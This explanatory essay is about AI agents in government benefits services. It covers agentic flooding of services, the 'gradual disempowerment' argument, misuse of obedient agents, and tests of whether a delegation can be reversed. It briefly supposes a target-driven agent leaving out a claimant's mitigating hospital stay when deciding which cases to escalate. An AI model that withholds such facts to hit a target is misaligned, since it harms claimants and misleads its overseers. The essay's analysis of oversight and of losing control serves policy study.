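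Parazzoli and Monge (2026) report in *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents* that Ukraine's Diia.AI agent already carries out government services through a chat window, and that Estonia is introducing an assistant called Bürokratt. Agencies should publish figures on how often such agents make mistakes and how easily people can get those mistakes corrected, because a launch is not evidence of either.

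Parazzoli and Monge cite RADAR, a World Bank-led comparison of 166 countries that measured how well agents can use public services. In every country, AI systems could describe these services better than agents could use them, and the gap was no smaller in richer countries. An agent that explains a benefit well may therefore still fail to submit the claim.

Advocates want agents to do much more. *The Agentic State* (2025), a white paper on agents in government, envisages back-office agents that make decisions based on performance targets and "escalate only edge cases" to people. The agent would then judge which cases are unusual. If its target is to recover money, it may treat a late report as routine and never mention that a hospital stay caused the delay.

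### When the public uses agents too

Agents also change how much the public asks of government. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, describe how agents strain services by sharply increasing the number or complexity of requests. They searched for examples in 12 countries, considered 2,288 services and kept 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable source that attributed the change to AI. In 58 of the 84 cases, officials made that attribution themselves.

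Schmitz and colleagues count ordinary chatbots as agents if they can use tools such as web search. In 87% of cases, the surge came from people using a language model to cheaply write legal or official text, which they usually submitted themselves. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Some letters were more than 4,000 pages long.

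The study can't show that AI caused these surges or how common they are. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and officials may blame AI for a backlog that has other causes. The count could also be too low, because a short form completed by an agent may look exactly like one completed by a person.

Some of the extra demand is welcome, because people who used to give up on a complicated form may now receive money they were entitled to. But many agencies budget on the assumption that some people won't claim, so even honest claims can overwhelm them.

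When requests become both longer and more numerous, the two increases multiply the work. Suppose an agency receives 2,000 appeals a year and spends three hours on each, or 6,000 hours in total. If agents increase the number to 10,000 and each appeal takes nine hours, the agency will need 90,000 hours, 15 times as many. Limiting each person to one appeal would not make the appeals shorter.

Governments responded in 56% of the cases. In 21 cases they introduced AI tools, in 14 they made requests harder to submit, and in 13 they made small changes to the service. Japanese authorities, for example, blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect measures like these to contain most flooding, but fees and compulsory appointments burden poorer and more vulnerable people most.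 They recommend that governments find out which services are most exposed, add digital identity checks to them, and determine in advance which responses are legal.

Parazzoli and Monge add that an agency usually can't tell whether a citizen intended what an agent submitted. They also warn that technical staff who cap the number of requests may end up deciding who gets a service, without any law or public debate.

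Agents are especially likely to increase the number of appeals, because appeals are usually written and a successful one can be worth a lot of money. If an agency uses agents to deal with the extra appeals, one agent could write an appeal and another reject it without any person considering the case. This could happen even though the claimant and the agency each had a good reason to use an agent.

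### How separate delegations could add up

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that many choices of this kind could leave people unable to steer their institutions, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
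2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, for example when companies use profits from AI to lobby for weaker rules.
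6. If several systems drift away from people's interests together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens, and eventually perhaps even to survive.

A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits with states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less.

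Some remedies for job losses caused by AI can backfire. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. This would protect people from poverty but give the government more power over them.

To people inside a benefits agency, the process could look like steady improvement. An agent sorts documents in the first year, drafts decisions in the third, decides routine cases in the fifth, and handles first appeals in the seventh. Waiting times fall at every stage. The agency also has less reason to train new caseworkers, since it expects to automate the work. Eventually nobody there may have decided a case from scratch for years, although no minister chose that outcome.

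Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive much of this. A company that insists on human approval may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals in defence or economic planning. A benefits office has no competitor, so it can keep requiring human approval for longer. The pressure on it comes mostly from tight budgets and rising demand, which agentic flooding would make worse.

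### Objections to the argument

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people steadily lose influence. Politics may well interrupt that progress. Boston shelved its new school timetable within two weeks of the vote because parents protested, and a government that automated too much could face a similar backlash. But those parents could see at once how the timetable affected their children, and people may not protest if they lose influence slowly while services improve.

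Another difficulty is that people without economic power can still have political power. Most pensioners don't work, but politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. Norway earns a great deal from oil and gas and has remained a democracy. These examples suggest elections can protect people even when the state doesn't need their labour. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on everyone else's work, and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still relies on its people to run the government. There has never been a state that needed hardly anyone, so historical examples can't settle the question.

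The argument also lacks estimates of how strong each effect is. Its third step is the most important to measure, because the danger is much smaller if votes and courts keep working after human labour loses its value. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking signs of lost influence, such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how complex laws have become. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and making democratic processes faster. They expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary fixes, because companies and countries will have a reason to evade limits that deny them some of AI's benefits. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

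The extreme outcome, in which people can no longer secure their own survival, depends on all six steps and is very uncertain. It is much more plausible that a single agency could lose the ability to work without its AI agents.

### Who controls the agents

Even if agents always obey, the people who give them orders can misuse them. At present a minister who wants to misuse a benefits system needs the cooperation of many officials. Suppose an unlawful order to stop opponents' payments has to pass through 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing it. If they act independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. If agents reduce the number of people involved to three, the chance falls to 14%.

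Real officials do not act independently, since they may all fear the same minister, but the example shows how automation can remove an unplanned check on power. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Agents could also be trained to refuse unlawful orders, and might do so more readily than people because they have no job to lose. But whoever controls their training or instructions might be able to remove that tendency from every copy at once.

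Suppliers could also gain power. If most of a government's departments use one company's model, an update could change thousands of decisions before any official notices, and the company could raise its prices because switching to another supplier would be difficult. Parazzoli and Monge add that an agency may come to depend on both the model's maker and the firm that coordinates its agents and holds the background information those agents need.

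A parliament can reduce these risks by dividing control. It can require two officials from different bodies to approve a change to the agent's instructions, and have the records sent automatically to an auditor whom the minister can't dismiss. The auditor would also need staff who can read the records without the supplier's help.

### Testing whether a decision can still be taken back

A government may keep the legal right to end a delegation long after it has lost the practical means. Here are five tests an agency could run:

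| Test | How to run it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who can do the work | Give officials real cases without the agent's notes | Too few can decide them correctly |
| Open data and models | Ask outsiders to reconstruct last month's decisions and run the model on the agency's computers | Only the supplier can read the records or run the model |
| A second supplier | Send some cases through another company's system | Switching would take months |
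| An expiry date | End the agent's authority unless the legislature renews it | The agency can't operate without renewal |
| Rehearsed manual operation | Run one office without the agent for a week | Urgent payments arrive late |

An agency can keep the ability to withdraw a faulty agent without keeping its whole former workforce, as long as it has enough officials to handle urgent cases. Suppose it receives 10,000 cases a month and needed 50 officials before it introduced agents, because each official can decide 200. If 3,000 of those cases can't wait, 15 officials could handle them in an emergency. But if the agency stops hiring once it introduces agents, and 15% of the remaining officials leave each year, it will have fewer than 15 in the eighth year. Keeping 15 officials costs money, and they need regular practice to keep their skills, but it lets the agency withdraw a faulty agent without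 leaving urgent claimants unpaid.

Open data means the agency holds its case files, instructions and records in a form that other systems can read. An open model, which the agency can download and run itself, protects the agency if the supplier closes or withdraws the service. The agency still needs computers and technicians to run the model, and its copy will contain any faults the model already had. A second supplier helps with those faults only if its system behaves differently, so the agency should check that the two suppliers' products aren't built on the same model.

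A delegation with an expiry date ends unless the legislature renews it, whereas one without continues until somebody finds the time and votes to end it. To win renewal, supporters have to make their case again, ideally with figures on errors, appeals and the latest rehearsal. But if the agency can no longer pay people without the agent, the legislature will have little choice but to renew, so the value of an expiry date depends on the results of the other tests.

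Hospitals already practise working on paper in case their computers fail. A benefits agency could run a similar rehearsal, starting with one office and keeping a team ready to take over urgent cases so that nobody misses their rent because of it. The agency should measure how many decisions the staff complete, how many are wrong, and which information they could not find.

Going back to manual work may sometimes be worse for claimants than keeping a flawed agent. If an agent makes far fewer mistakes than officials, the best fallback for routine cases may be another agent or a simpler program, with people handling urgent and disputed cases. The agency still has to test the fallback before it needs it.

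Agencies that each pass these tests could still fail together. Ten agencies might all plan to switch to the same second supplier, or to rehire the same retired caseworkers. Each plan would work if only one agency needed it, but a fault in a model they all share would make all ten need their plans in the same week. A government should also rehearse several agencies losing their main supplier at once.
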